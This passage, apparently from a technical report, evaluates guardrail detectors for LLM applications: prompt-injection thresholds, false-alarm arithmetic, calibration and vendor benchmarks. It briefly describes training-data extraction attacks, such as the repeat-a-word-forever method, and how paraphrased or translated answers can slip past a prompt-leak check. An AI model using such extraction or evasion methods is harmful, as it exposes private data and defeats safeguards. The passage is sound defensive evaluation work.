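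The result depends on which comparison the validator uses. Suppose the system prompt has 2,000 characters and the answer is a 100-character sentence copied from it. Rapidfuzz's basic ratio divides twice the number of matching characters by the combined length of the two texts, which gives 200/2,100, or 9.5%. A comparison with the best-matching part of the prompt would give 100%. Neither method would reliably catch a paraphrase. If the prompt says "Never refund more than £200 without a manager's approval" and the assistant explains that somebody senior has to sign off larger refunds, the customer has learned the rule from an answer that shares few words with it. A translation, or an answer with hyphens between its letters, could also get through.

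### How accurate is the detection?

Accuracy figures for these scanners are scarce. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy whose teams have used Presidio in companies with strict rules on sharing data, warned in November that Presidio "isn't foolproof" and may miss sensitive information. The warning draws on independent experience but includes no error rates. Protect AI's documentation lists average processing times of 38 to 244 milliseconds for the Anonymize scanner across six hardware configurations, but no recall or false positive rate for any type of personal data.

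Language support is also unclear. Protect AI claims detection in English and Chinese, but adds a note that detection is currently "English-specific". Contributors added Chinese support in February 2024, so the note may be out of date.

The main published comparison comes from a vendor and predates 2025. In December 2024 Rajpal announced a personal-data validator that combines rules with trained classifiers:

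| | F1 | Time on a GPU | Time on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI's validator | 0.652 | 70 ms | 653 ms |
| Presidio | 0.370 | 16 ms | 16 ms |

Rajpal called the dataset diverse but did not name it or break the scores down by language or type of data. A single score can combine near-perfect detection of e-mail addresses with poor detection of names. F1 also doesn't show whether a detector's mistakes are missed data or false alarms. The validator's score of 0.652 is compatible with any recall from 48%, with no false alarms, to 100%, with more than half of its flags wrong. Presidio's score could partly reflect its default threshold of 0, which returns even weak matches, if Rajpal's team left that setting unchanged.

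For privacy, recall per message is more useful than recall per detail. If a scanner finds 90% of personal details and its misses are independent, it fully masks 0.9³ = 73% of messages that contain three details. In the other 27%, at least one detail reaches the provider.

### Models that memorise their training data

AI researchers usually use "data leakage" differently, to mean a model reproducing its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) had GPT-2 generate large numbers of texts and looked for memorised passages. They ranked the texts partly by perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for the model to predict, which is unusually low for memorised text. They confirmed more than 600 passages from the training data, some containing people's names and contact details. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production)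 Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began to produce other text, some of it copied from its training data. They collected more than 10,000 such passages for about $200.

Most defences studied in this field change how the model is trained. Developers can remove duplicates from the training data, because models memorise repeated passages more readily, or use differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. A guardrail package can do neither, because it works with a model that has already been trained.

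LLM Guard does have one link to this research. Protect AI says the tool masks prompts because some providers may train their models on customers' requests. Such training is risky because models can memorise what they are trained on, so a later model could repeat John Doe's address to a stranger. If the scanner removes the address first, the later model can't learn it from that message. Developers also use similar tools to remove personal details from training data.

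A more typical motive is legal compliance. In *Deploying Privacy Guardrails for LLMs*, Asthana, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied OneShield Privacy Guard in two real deployments, one of them multilingual, and presented compliance with privacy laws in Europe and California as a central requirement. Law and customers' needs explain most of what is in these scanners. The documentation of the Anonymize, Deanonymize and Secrets scanners cites no research on memorisation and explains how they work entirely in terms of pattern matching, NER and older software, though the developers may still have read that research.

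A personal-data check on the model's output would flag a memorised phone number like any other. It cannot tell where a number came from, so it could also remove the shop's own customer service line. It would let through memorised text without personal details, such as a page of a novel or a company's private code. To recognise such text, a check would need the training data or the model's token probabilities, and a company that rents its model often has neither.

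For the online shop, another customer's details are more likely to leak from the order database than from the model's training data. If the assistant retrieves the wrong record, an output check may catch the other customer's name and address before they are shown. Limiting which records the assistant can open would prevent the mistake without having to recognise names.

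## Who sets the default thresholds, and what follows from them?

A package's maintainers usually set its default thresholds, although on the Guardrails Hub an outside contributor may do so. NVIDIA derived the thresholds for its two perplexity rules from data and published its method. Most other defaults are round numbers with no stated reason. Whoever sets a default also decides roughly how many ordinary customers an application will turn away, usually without having seen any of its traffic.

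### The published defaults

The table covers the three packages and Presidio, the Microsoft tool that all three can use to find personal data.

| Check | Threshold | Where and when | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails, length rule | 89.79 | Documentation, July 2024 to June 2026 | Data: mean score of a set of jailbreaks |
| NeMo Guardrails, suffix rule | 1845.65 | Documentation, July 2024 to June 2026 | Data: second-lowest perplexity of 50 generated attacks |
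| NeMo Guardrails, fact-checking | 0.5 | Documentation, undated | Midpoint of the scale |
| LLM Guard, prompt injection | 0.5 | Documentation example, April 2024 or later | Midpoint, no stated reason |
| LLM Guard, prompt injection | 0.75 | Demo application, March 2024 or later | No stated reason |
| LLM Guard, personal data | 0 | Demo application, March 2024 or later | Bottom of the scale, no stated reason |
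| Presidio | 0 | Documentation, undated | Bottom of the scale, returns every match |
| Guardrails Hub, Prompt Injection Detector | 0.8 | Validator page, October 2025 | No stated reason |

NVIDIA's two numbers are also the defaults in the code, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.server*. A developer can replace them with any number above zero.

Protect AI's documentation for LLM Guard sets the prompt-injection scanner's threshold to 0.5, but the company's demo application on Hugging Face starts it at 0.75. Both examples set the threshold explicitly, so neither shows the default that applies when a developer omits the setting. The demo starts other scanners at 0.6 for banned topics, 0.7 for gibberish and 0.95 for program code. This variation suggests that someone adjusted the values after seeing results. The changelog records one clear case, in May 2024, when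 Protect AI raised the gibberish threshold to reduce false positives, but the company published neither the old value nor any error rates.

The Hub's prompt injection validator came from a developer with an address at another company, Zamp. According to Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* (2025), it uses a language model, by default the old gpt-3.5-turbo, to score each prompt between 0 and 1, and fails any prompt that scores above 0.8. The default action on failure is "noop", which lets the text through, so a developer who doesn't choose another action gets no protection at any threshold.

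Other vendors set different default thresholds for prompt injection. The default is 0.6 in Mend's *Prompt injection detection*, 0.7 in Coralogix's *Prompt injection* and 90 out of 100 in Cloud APIM's *Prompt injection*. These numbers don't show which product is strictest, because each applies to a different detector's scores.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose the online shop's assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. The first row of the next table uses the error rates that NVIDIA published for its length rule. The second keeps the same recall but assumes a much lower false positive rate. The third uses the figures for the default threshold of 0.5 in *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic*, 0DIN's guide to its detector for jailbreaks and injections.

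| Check | Recall | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Precision if only 10 requests are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's length rule | 31.19% | 7.44% | 31 | 737 | 4% | 0.4% |
| Strict check with the same recall | 31.19% | 0.1% | 31 | 10 | 76% | 24% |
| SusFactor | 88% | 9% | 88 | 891 | 9% | 1% |

The false positive rate matters far more here than recall. If the length rule caught all 100 attacks and still flagged 7.44% of harmless requests, its precision would rise only to 12%. The strict check is hypothetical, because making a real detector that strict usually lowers its recall.

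0DIN likewise warns that its own product's default threshold is not safe for automatic blocking on realistic traffic unless the developer allows for these false alarms, for example by sending flagged prompts to a person.

Precision is misleadingly high on test sets because they contain so many attacks. On a set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, SusFactor's precision would be 91%. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested LLM Guard and two similar tools on 11,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. On that mix, even a check with the length rule's error rates would have a precision of 98%. Gakh and Bahsi also measured false positive rates, which are more useful for predicting performance in an application because they don't change with the share of attacks.

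### Several checks at once

False alarms add up when an application runs several checks. If five checks each flag 2% of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, 90.4% of harmless requests (0.98⁵) pass all five, and at least one check flags the other 9.6%.

If five checks each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they block about 9.6%. That is close to the maximum of 10%, which would occur if no two checks wrongly blocked the same request. The total would stay at 2% if all five wrongly blocked the same requests. Real checks probably fall somewhere in between, since a long message with pasted code can trigger several detectors. To block no more than 1% of harmless requests with five independent checks, a developer has to hold each one to about 0.2%.

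Adding more checks doesn't necessarily improve recall. Five detectors for prompt injection may catch attacks that one would miss, but an application more often runs one check each for injection, toxicity, personal data, banned topics and gibberish. Users then face false alarms from all five checks, even though each danger still has only one detector.

LLM Guard's demo turns on all 14 of its scanners by default. If each scanner wrongly blocked 2% of harmless requests, together they would block about a quarter of them, although simple rules such as a length limit should make fewer mistakes. One scanner forbids the strings "test", "hello" and "world". These are obviously placeholders, but a developer who copied the settings would flag every customer who began with "hello".

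The same arithmetic applies to long conversations and documents. If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, it has a 9.6% chance of interrupting a conversation of ten harmless messages. Some software splits a long document into pieces and flags the whole document if any piece scores too high, so a threshold that works on short questions can be too low for a pasted contract.

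### Why 0.5 means different things in two models

A detector's score is calibrated if it matches the share of texts with that score that are attacks. For example, 80% of the texts that score 0.8 should be attacks. Many detectors produce scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities but aren't calibrated.

One cause is overconfidence. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, cite research by Guo and colleagues showing that modern neural networks tend to give higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies. A common correction is temperature scaling. For a classifier with raw scores z₁ for "attack" and z₂ for "harmless", it divides the difference by a number T before turning it into a probability:

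p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂) / T))

With a difference of 6, the classifier's score is 99.8% without correction (T = 1) and 88% with T = 3. A developer finds T by fitting it to labelled examples. The correction keeps the texts in the same order, so it doesn't help the detector distinguish attacks from harmless prompts. It changes only the score at each operating point, so with T = 3 a text needs a larger difference to reach a threshold of 0.9 than it did without correction.

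The share of attacks in the calibration data matters even more. Odds make the adjustment easy (a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1):

odds in real traffic = odds from the score × (odds of an attack in real traffic / odds of an attack in the calibration data)

Suppose one detector is calibrated on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, and it gives a message a score of 0.5. In the shop's traffic, where 1 message in 100 is an attack, that score means a 1% chance of an attack, and a score of 0.99 means only a 50% chance. A score of 0.5 from a second detector, calibrated on traffic like the shop's, would mean a 50% chance. This calculation assumes that the shop's attacks resemble the attacks in the first detector's calibration data, and that its harmless messages resemble the harmless prompts there, which is seldom quite true.

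Scores written by a language model are harder to interpret, because the model doesn't calculate a probability. Cloud APIM's expected scores for five sample messages are 0, 0, 90, 95 and 100. If judges tend to write round numbers, it matters whether a score equal to the threshold is blocked. Cloud APIM blocks a message that scores exactly 90, while the Hub's validator passes one that scores exactly 0.8. If a judge habitually wrote 0.8 for "probably an attack", the validator would pass those messages. Developers can also change the judge, and the new model may use the scale differently while the threshold stays at 0.8.

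Some scales even run the other way. In Cloudflare's *Prompt injection*, scores go from 1 to 99 and a low score indicates an attack.

In LLM Guard, the risk score that an application receives may differ from the classifier's probability. In November 2023 the package's original makers began calculating the prompt-injection scanner's score from the threshold, and in May 2025 Protect AI changed how risk scores are calculated and marked the change as breaking. A sample integration from Flowable, which makes business process automation software, lists every LLM Guard scanner with a score above 0.5 as having failed, although the scanners have quite different detectors and thresholds.

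### Weighing the two mistakes

With a calibrated score, a developer can calculate the threshold from the costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a message is an attack, C_fp the cost of blocking a harmless message, and C_fn the cost of letting an attack through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and allowing has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Blocking is cheaper when

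p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for blocking a message is a 0.5 probability that it is an attack. If a missed attack is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the shop should block some messages that are very probably harmless.

The estimated probability of an attack has to be accurate for the shop's own traffic. If a detector was calibrated on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, a score of 0.83 corresponds to a 4.8% probability of an attack in the shop. If only one message in a thousand were an attack, the right threshold would be a score of 0.98.

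Working the calculation backwards shows that, for that detector, when 1% of inputs are attacks, the default of 0.5 is the best threshold only if a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio could be reasonable for an assistant that can issue refunds or read other customers' orders. It is hard to defend for one that only answers questions about kettles, where a successful attack might produce nothing worse than an embarrassing screenshot.

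The cost of a false alarm depends on what the application does with a flagged message. If the message goes to a colleague who can release it within a minute, a false alarm might cost a tenth as much as it would if the application refused the message outright. The ratio of the cost of a missed attack to the cost of a false alarm then rises from 20 to 200, and if 1% of messages are attacks, the threshold drops from 0.83 to 0.33. Few companies can confidently estimate either cost, but 0DIN points out that even a rough ratio helps in choosing between a high and a low threshold.

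### One threshold for sixteen datasets

Vendors can make a detector look better by choosing a separate threshold for each test set. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) criticise this practice in *GATE AI* and use one threshold for 16 public datasets with 12,111 samples in total. They work for Constellation Network and tested its product, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

They trained the detector five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the data and scoring the samples left out. They then picked the threshold with the highest F1 among those that flagged at most 1% of the harmless samples. The table compares this threshold with the one that gives the highest F1 without that limit. The last column is calculated from their figures.

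| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision with 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 with at most 1% false positives | 95.4% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 49% |
| 0.5 (best F1 without a limit) | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.5% | 19% |

The 0.5 threshold is better by F1 alone, at 98.7% against 97.4%. In an application where 1% of requests are attacks, it would catch three or four more attacks per 10,000 requests but raise over 300 more false alarms. Its F1 is higher because about 73% of the test samples were attacks, a share that can be calculated from a baseline the researchers report.

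Goehausen and Sousa justify the 1% limit on false positives by saying that people start to ignore or bypass a detector above roughly that rate. They attribute this to operators' reports but cite none. They also chose the threshold using the same scores they used for the result, so the measured rate of 1.0% is expected. This probably makes the figures only slightly too good, because they had more than 3,000 harmless samples and only one number to choose.

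A limit on the average doesn't hold for every kind of text. At the common threshold, the detector flagged 2.7% of the sentences in NotInject, which are harmless but contain words typical of attacks. On 125 samples from BIPIA, the set of instructions hidden in e-mails and tables, its F1 was 80.2%. A threshold chosen for BIPIA alone raised F1 to 91.9% with no false alarms on that set. The researchers acknowledge that the 91.9% is somewhat optimistic because they chose and tested that threshold on the same samples. But the gap suggests that an e-mail screener may need a different threshold from a chatbot, even with the same detector.

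Searching for the threshold with the best F1 didn't produce a precise value either. When the researchers repeated the search within each of the five training rounds, the thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, yet F1 on the unseen data stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. This suggests that F1 hardly changes across that range and is therefore a poor guide to where the threshold should be, though the researchers describe the thresholds as tightly clustered.

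### Choosing a threshold on real traffic

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by measuring the detector on the application's own messages:

1. Run the check without letting it block anything, and log every score.
2. Label a random sample of the messages as attacks or harmless, without looking at the scores.
3. Decide what false positive rate is tolerable, and find the lowest threshold that meets it.
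4. Read off the recall at that threshold.

Some packages make the first step easy. By default, Mend's check only reports, and the Hub validator's "noop" action does nearly the same. The log will contain customers' names and addresses, so it needs the same protection as any other customer record.

Suppose the shop receives 2,000 messages a day and can tolerate ten wrong refusals, or 0.5%. The developer sorts 1,000 harmless messages from the sample by score and puts the threshold between the fifth and sixth highest, which leaves five messages above it. With so few false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%, or 3 to 23 wrong refusals a day. 0DIN recommends at least 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, and 1,000 of each to tell a false positive rate of 2% from one of 5%. Very strict thresholds need larger samples. If none of 300 harmless messages triggers the check,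 the developer can be fairly sure only that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless messages, none of which triggers the check.

Recall is harder to measure because real attacks are scarce. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about ten attacks. Labeling only the flagged messages would leave the missed attacks out of the count. Staff can write additional attacks, or the developer can borrow public ones. 0DIN advises against choosing a threshold on public collections of jailbreaks because they look nothing like everyday prompts. This matters less when measuring only recall, since attackers can copy the same public jailbreaks. The developer should still leave out collections used to train the detector, and 0DIN names three such collections for SusFactor.

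The same sample can be used to compare several detectors, as long as their thresholds give the same false positive rate. Akinrele and Gowda found that the best type of detector changed with the test data. Transformer models, the family that includes DeBERTa, were strongest overall, but a simpler model based on the words in a prompt was competitive on a set of difficult examples. For agents, it may be better to limit lost usefulness, as in Meta's AgentDojo comparison, than to limit false positives.

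SusFactor gives most prompts a score very close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold slightly around 0.5 barely changes its verdicts. A very low false positive rate requires a threshold near 0.99, which lowers recall considerably. If Protect AI's classifier behaves similarly, the choice between 0.5 and 0.75 matters less than it seems, and the demo's slider, which moves in steps of 0.05, is too coarse near 1, where small changes matter most.

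If recall is too low at the false-alarm rate the developer can tolerate, the developer can use two thresholds. In 0DIN's example, the developer lets prompts that score below 0.5 through, sends the middle group to a person and blocks only the highest scores, perhaps those above 0.9. The middle group could also go to a slower check, as in Corll's design. When 1% of prompts are attacks, more than 90% of a human review queue can easily be false alarms, and reviewers will soon stop paying attention.

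A company can use more than one threshold. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) describes one server that holds a separate configuration for each department, so programmers who often paste code could have a higher threshold than the customer service team. 0DIN recommends repeating the measurement about once a quarter and after every new version of the detector.

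### Why ship a default at all?

A new application has no traffic to measure. Without a default, its developer would have to choose a threshold before seeing any scores, and would probably choose worse than maintainers who have run the detector on thousands of examples. A default also lets a check work as soon as the developer installs it, which may be better than having no check while they collect data. 0DIN describes its default of 0.5 as a reasonable starting point that is almost certainly not the best choice for a particular application.

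Cloudflare lets the customer choose the threshold. It returns a score instead of a verdict because some prompts are ambiguous, such as a request for creative writing that resembles an attack. But its documentation divides the scale into bands of high, moderate and low likelihood and gives "less than 50" as an example of a strict threshold. A developer in a hurry could adopt that number, so it may become a default in practice.

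Maintainers could make their default thresholds more useful by publishing the error rates measured at them. Developers can't infer the false alarm rate from "0.5" alone, but a note such as "0.5, which flagged 9% of harmless prompts in our test" would give them a reason to measure false alarms before blocking anyone. NVIDIA and 0DIN both publish error rates for their defaults.

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often developers change the default thresholds. NVIDIA's tutorial has readers paste both perplexity thresholds into their own configuration, so many applications probably run with exactly those values. The values, 89.79 and 1845.65, would be easy to count in public code because hardly anyone would write them for another reason. A search would miss private code, though, and it couldn't distinguish developers who tested the defaults and kept them from those who never looked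 at them.

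## Can developers tell how well a check works?

Developers usually can't tell from a check's documentation how well it works. Some pages give no error rates. Many of the underlying detectors have public test scores, but two scores with the same name may measure different things, and a detector that scores well on one kind of text may not score well on another.

### One check from each package

The table covers one check against attacks from each package and compares what a developer can read about each check. The LLM Guard column is based on the model card of the classifier that its scanner uses.

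| | NeMo Guardrails: perplexity rules | LLM Guard: prompt-injection classifier | Guardrails AI: Prompt Injection Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source paper | Link to the attack's code, but not to the papers on perplexity filters | None | None |
| Data | Data behind both thresholds | 7 of 22 public training datasets | None |
| Error rates | Recall and false positive rate for each rule | Precision and recall on new datasets | None |
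| Languages | English only | English only | Not stated |
| Known failures | More false alarms on code and other languages | Does not detect jailbreaks | Unusable replies from the judge |

The last column is nearly empty partly because Guardrails AI's validator has no trained model of its own. It sends each prompt to a language model that the developer chooses, and the error rates depend on that choice. The contributor could still have measured them for the default model, gpt-3.5-turbo. The validator's page defines an injection as a prompt that is "not typical for a human to ask", and its example is emotional blackmail. That definition would include a customer's question about whether a kettle can boil wine, and it could leave out a plainly worded order to approve a refund. The page does cover one kind of failure, an unusable reply from the model, in which case the validator rejects the prompt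 unless the developer changes a setting.

One page per package is a small sample, and pages within a package differ. NVIDIA's page on hallucination, for example, does name its source paper.

Model cards can contain warnings that a developer needs. In the card for a model that finds personal data, NVIDIA (2026) warns that performance varies with the subject, the format and the threshold, and recommends human review where mistakes would be serious. The card also links to the model's training dataset and the GLiNER model it was built on.

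### Two F1 scores that do not compare

Developers can also look for published scores, which are often F1 scores. Suppose one detector has an F1 of 0.80 and another has 0.64. The first looks clearly better, but these invented figures show how the scores could have come about:

| | Attacks in the test | Harmless prompts | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A, threshold 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
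| Detector B, threshold 0.5 | 100 | 900 | 90% | 10% | 0.64 |
| Detector B, best threshold for this test | 100 | 900 | 80% | 2% | 0.81 |

At a threshold of 0.5, detector B catches more attacks than detector A and flags half as many harmless prompts. B's F1 is lower only because attacks were rarer in its test. With the same error rates on 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts, B would have an F1 of 0.90. B's developers could also have published an F1 of 0.81 from their original test by choosing the threshold after seeing the results.

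### Mozilla.ai's registry of scores

Mozilla.ai's 2026 registry for its any-guardrail package is designed to prevent such comparisons. *Benchmarks & Model Cards* explains that every score carries five details:

- **Dataset revision.** ToxicChat, for example, exists in versions labelled 1123 and 0124.
- **Label mapping.** This records which of the dataset's labels count as a true case. ToxicChat has separate human labels for toxicity and for jailbreaking, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, so the same verdicts can earn two different scores.
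- **Metric.** F1, recall and AUC are different metrics.
- **Threshold policy.** An F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 differs from the best F1 at any threshold.
- **Harness.** This is the program that prepares the texts, runs the detector and reads its answers.

The software puts two scores in the same ranking only if all five details match. It shows a missing score as a dash, never as zero. Each score has a source, either a link to the published result or the version of the program that measured it. A separate flag marks known contamination.

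The test harness can change a result substantially. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) gave the same 1,445 prompts to a 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma model in seven prompt templates, and its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard varied by only one percentage point in the same experiment, so sensitivity to the template differs between models.

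The registry's entries omit some of the information it was designed to record. The *Deepset* and *PIGuard* pages list the revision of every dataset as "unspecified". The matching rule treats two unspecified revisions as equal, even if the tests used different versions of the data. With a revision number, a reader could check whether Mozilla.ai used the same NotInject sentences as Li and Liu, who got a much higher false positive rate for the Deepset classifier.

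The threshold policy on these pages is "native-valid", meaning Mozilla.ai used each detector's own verdict. This tests what a developer would get without changing any settings. But the same ranking can then compare detectors at very different operating points, and one with lower recall might just have a higher threshold for flagging content.

The contamination flags also depend on judgment. Mozilla.ai flags the Deepset classifier's score on the deepset data because the classifier was trained on that dataset. It also flags PIGuard's score on NotInject, although Li and Liu trained PIGuard on similar sentences rather than the test sentences themselves. It does not flag PIGuard's scores on BIPIA, even though the training data included attacks from another part of BIPIA. In both PIGuard cases, the training data resembles the test data without repeating it, so a reader might expect Mozilla.ai to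 flag both or neither.

Coverage also has gaps. The *Lakera Guard* page, which covers a commercial service, has no results yet. The registry covers the detectors that any-guardrail can run, and its *Guardrails* catalogue has no entry for rules such as NVIDIA's perplexity checks. A developer using one of the three packages may find a score for the model inside a check, but not for the whole check with the threshold and settings it ships with.

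### The AI Guardrails Index

On 12 February 2025, Guardrails AI's *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025) announced a comparison of more than 20 products in six categories. The company's own checks came first in all six, according to the front page of Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index*:

| Category | Best check | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Detect Jailbreak | 0.81 |
| Personal data | Guardrails PII | 0.65 |
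| Content moderation | Toxic Language | 0.72 |
| Topic restriction | Restrict to Topic (Hybrid) | 0.93 |
| Competitor mentions | Competitor Check | 0.67 |
| Hallucination | ProvenanceLLM | 0.77 |

Guardrails AI chose the categories, assembled the data and ran the tests, and the winning products were its own. A company in that position can favour its products without falsifying anything, for example by testing them on the kinds of text it had in mind when it built them. In the category for recognising competitors, one of the other products tested was Google's general service for finding names in text, which was not designed specifically for that task.

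Two of the wins were narrow. On the jailbreak leaderboard of the *AI Guardrails Index*, Detect Jailbreak scored 0.8118 and Claude 3 Haiku, a small general-purpose model from Anthropic, scored 0.8101. The dataset contained 2,950 attacks, so the gap amounts to catching about ten more of them. Sampling error could make either score about 0.01 too high or too low, so the test cannot show which is better.

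In its comments on this result, the company refers to "Max F1", which normally means the F1 at the best threshold for the test data. If the company uses the term that way, the score may be higher than a developer would get with the validator's default threshold. Choosing the threshold this way also favours detectors with adjustable scores over an LLM judge that answers only yes or no, although the leaderboard does not specify the form of Claude's output.

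The *AI Guardrails Index* scores ProvenanceLLM at 0.7662 and MiniCheck at 0.7516 for detecting hallucinations, on a dataset with 693 errors. MiniCheck took less than a sixth of the time. The leaderboard lists 4.2651 milliseconds for ProvenanceLLM and 0.6898 for MiniCheck, but these must be seconds, since no large language model could judge an answer in four milliseconds. For a live customer chat, many developers would prefer MiniCheck despite its slightly lower score.

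The ranking of checks for competitors' names depended on the choice of metric. According to the *AI Guardrails Index*, the winning check, from Guardrails AI, caught 82% of the mentions and had an F1 of 0.6653. Those figures imply a precision of 56%, so more than four in ten of its flags were wrong. Google's and Microsoft's services missed over half of the mentions but flagged fewer than one harmless text in 2,000. A detector that caught exactly half of the mentions and never raised a false alarm would have nearly the same F1 as the winner, 0.667. Guardrails AI argues that a missed mention is usually worse than an extra manual review, but a shop that automatically blocks flagged answers might prefer fewer false alarms.

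Guardrails AI says in *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here* that it released the datasets and the code, so competitors can repeat the tests or look for unfair examples. They could not do this for the company's December 2024 announcement because it did not name the data it used.

Other companies rely on outside testers. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* advertises IBM's own models, but the ranking comes from GuardBench, a leaderboard that IBM describes as third-party. IBM's Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places. Artificial Analysis produced its comparison in partnership with NVIDIA and included several NVIDIA models. It says it did the analysis independently, and it published every prompt it used. It also reports recall separately from the share of safe content each model lets through, so a developer can see which kind of mistake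 lowered a score.

### From public prompts to new ones

Even a fair test may not predict how a detector handles different attacks. In November 2025 Young tested ten guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether content is harmful, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Young reports the difference in accuracy between the two sets for nine of the models. The table shows five of them, and the other four were 38 to 46 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts.

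| Model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Fall in points | Harmless prompts judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 34% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 9% |

Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy is too large for sample size to explain. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new prompts, so Qwen3Guard's accuracy on them could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 42%, still far below 91%. Granite Guardian's measured accuracy fell by 6.5 points, which is less than the margin, so its true accuracy may not have fallen.

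The two sets also contain different shares of attacks. Young wanted the models to refuse 135 of the 145 new prompts, while the public set included about 500 harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score 93% on the new prompts, and one that accepted everything would score 7%, so the new prompts favor models that refuse readily. Granite Guardian 3.2 and the small Llama Guard had the smallest falls, but they also made by far the most mistakes on harmless prompts. Young recommends them where new attacks are likely, but with either one the shop would wrongly refuse many customers.

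Qwen3Guard's performance still falls when the harmless prompts are left out. Judging from Young's figures, it caught about 90% of the public attacks and between 29% and 36% of the new ones. Granite Guardian caught about half of each. These estimates are approximate because the counts of harmless prompts from each source add up to 100 more than the stated total.

Young suggests contamination as a possible cause based on the fall in accuracy, but did not search the models' training data for the test prompts. Young acknowledges that contamination "cannot be definitively proven" and that a difference between the two kinds of prompt could also explain the result.

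That second explanation is plausible, because the new prompts are very different from the public ones. A typical public prompt is an outright request for malware. In one of the new prompts, which could have come from a customer of the online shop, the writer admits that the 30-day return period is over, explains that a grandmother has died, and asks for help getting a refund. Young classes this as social engineering. A model trained to recognise violence, crime and hate is unlikely to flag it, and the answer should depend on the shop's returns policy anyway. Another new prompt is a question about how lockpicking works, for a locksmith's apprenticeship. Young classes it as a boundary case, and the error rates imply that the models were supposed to refuse most prompts in that group.

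A better test for contamination would use newly written prompts that are as direct as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught new requests for malware as reliably as the old ones, memorised test prompts could not explain its high public score. If it missed them, contamination would be much more likely. The evidence of contamination is already stronger for the Deepset classifier and for NVIDIA's random forest, though in NVIDIA's case it is only circumstantial.

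Results can also vary between subjects without any contamination. *GuardSet-X* (2025) tested 19 guard models in eight fields, including finance, law and writing code, and found that many models' F1 scores varied widely between risk categories. A bank and an online shop could therefore need different models, even if both looked at the same average score.

### General judges on faulty function calls

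An LLM judge with a customisable prompt has no fixed task, so developers may not find a score for the task they give it. Mozilla.ai's *FlowJudge* page, for example, describes a judge that applies whatever criteria and scoring guide the developer supplies. A developer could reasonably try it on function calls, the structured requests an AI agent makes to use its tools.

In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested FlowJudge and a similar model, GLIDER, on 13,054 function calls from the HammerBench dataset, each labeled as correct or incorrect. The models were prompted to check whether each call had enough parameters, suited the user's request, and named a function on the agent's list of tools. A call had to meet all three conditions to pass.

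| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge, no examples | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| GLIDER, no examples | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| FlowJudge, three examples in the prompt | 0.61 to 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.5 |

Adding examples helped FlowJudge. With GLIDER, the researchers had to abandon the attempt because the model judged the examples instead of the actual calls.

The scores are hard to interpret beyond showing that both judges did badly. Mozilla.ai describes an even split between several kinds of call, only one of which was correct, so most must have been faulty. A precision of 0.44 is therefore worse than flagging calls at random if the scores measure how well the judges found faulty calls, but much better than chance if they measure how well the judges recognised correct ones. Mozilla.ai does not specify which in the article, and the label mapping in its own registry would have shown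 which.

FlowJudge also disagreed with itself. Mozilla.ai ran the version with examples three times and measured the agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when two runs agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. The three comparisons gave 0.26, 0.27 and 0.27. If each run had passed half of the calls, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.27 would mean two runs agreed on about 64% of the calls. In that case, more than a third of the verdicts would change if the developer ran the same check again.

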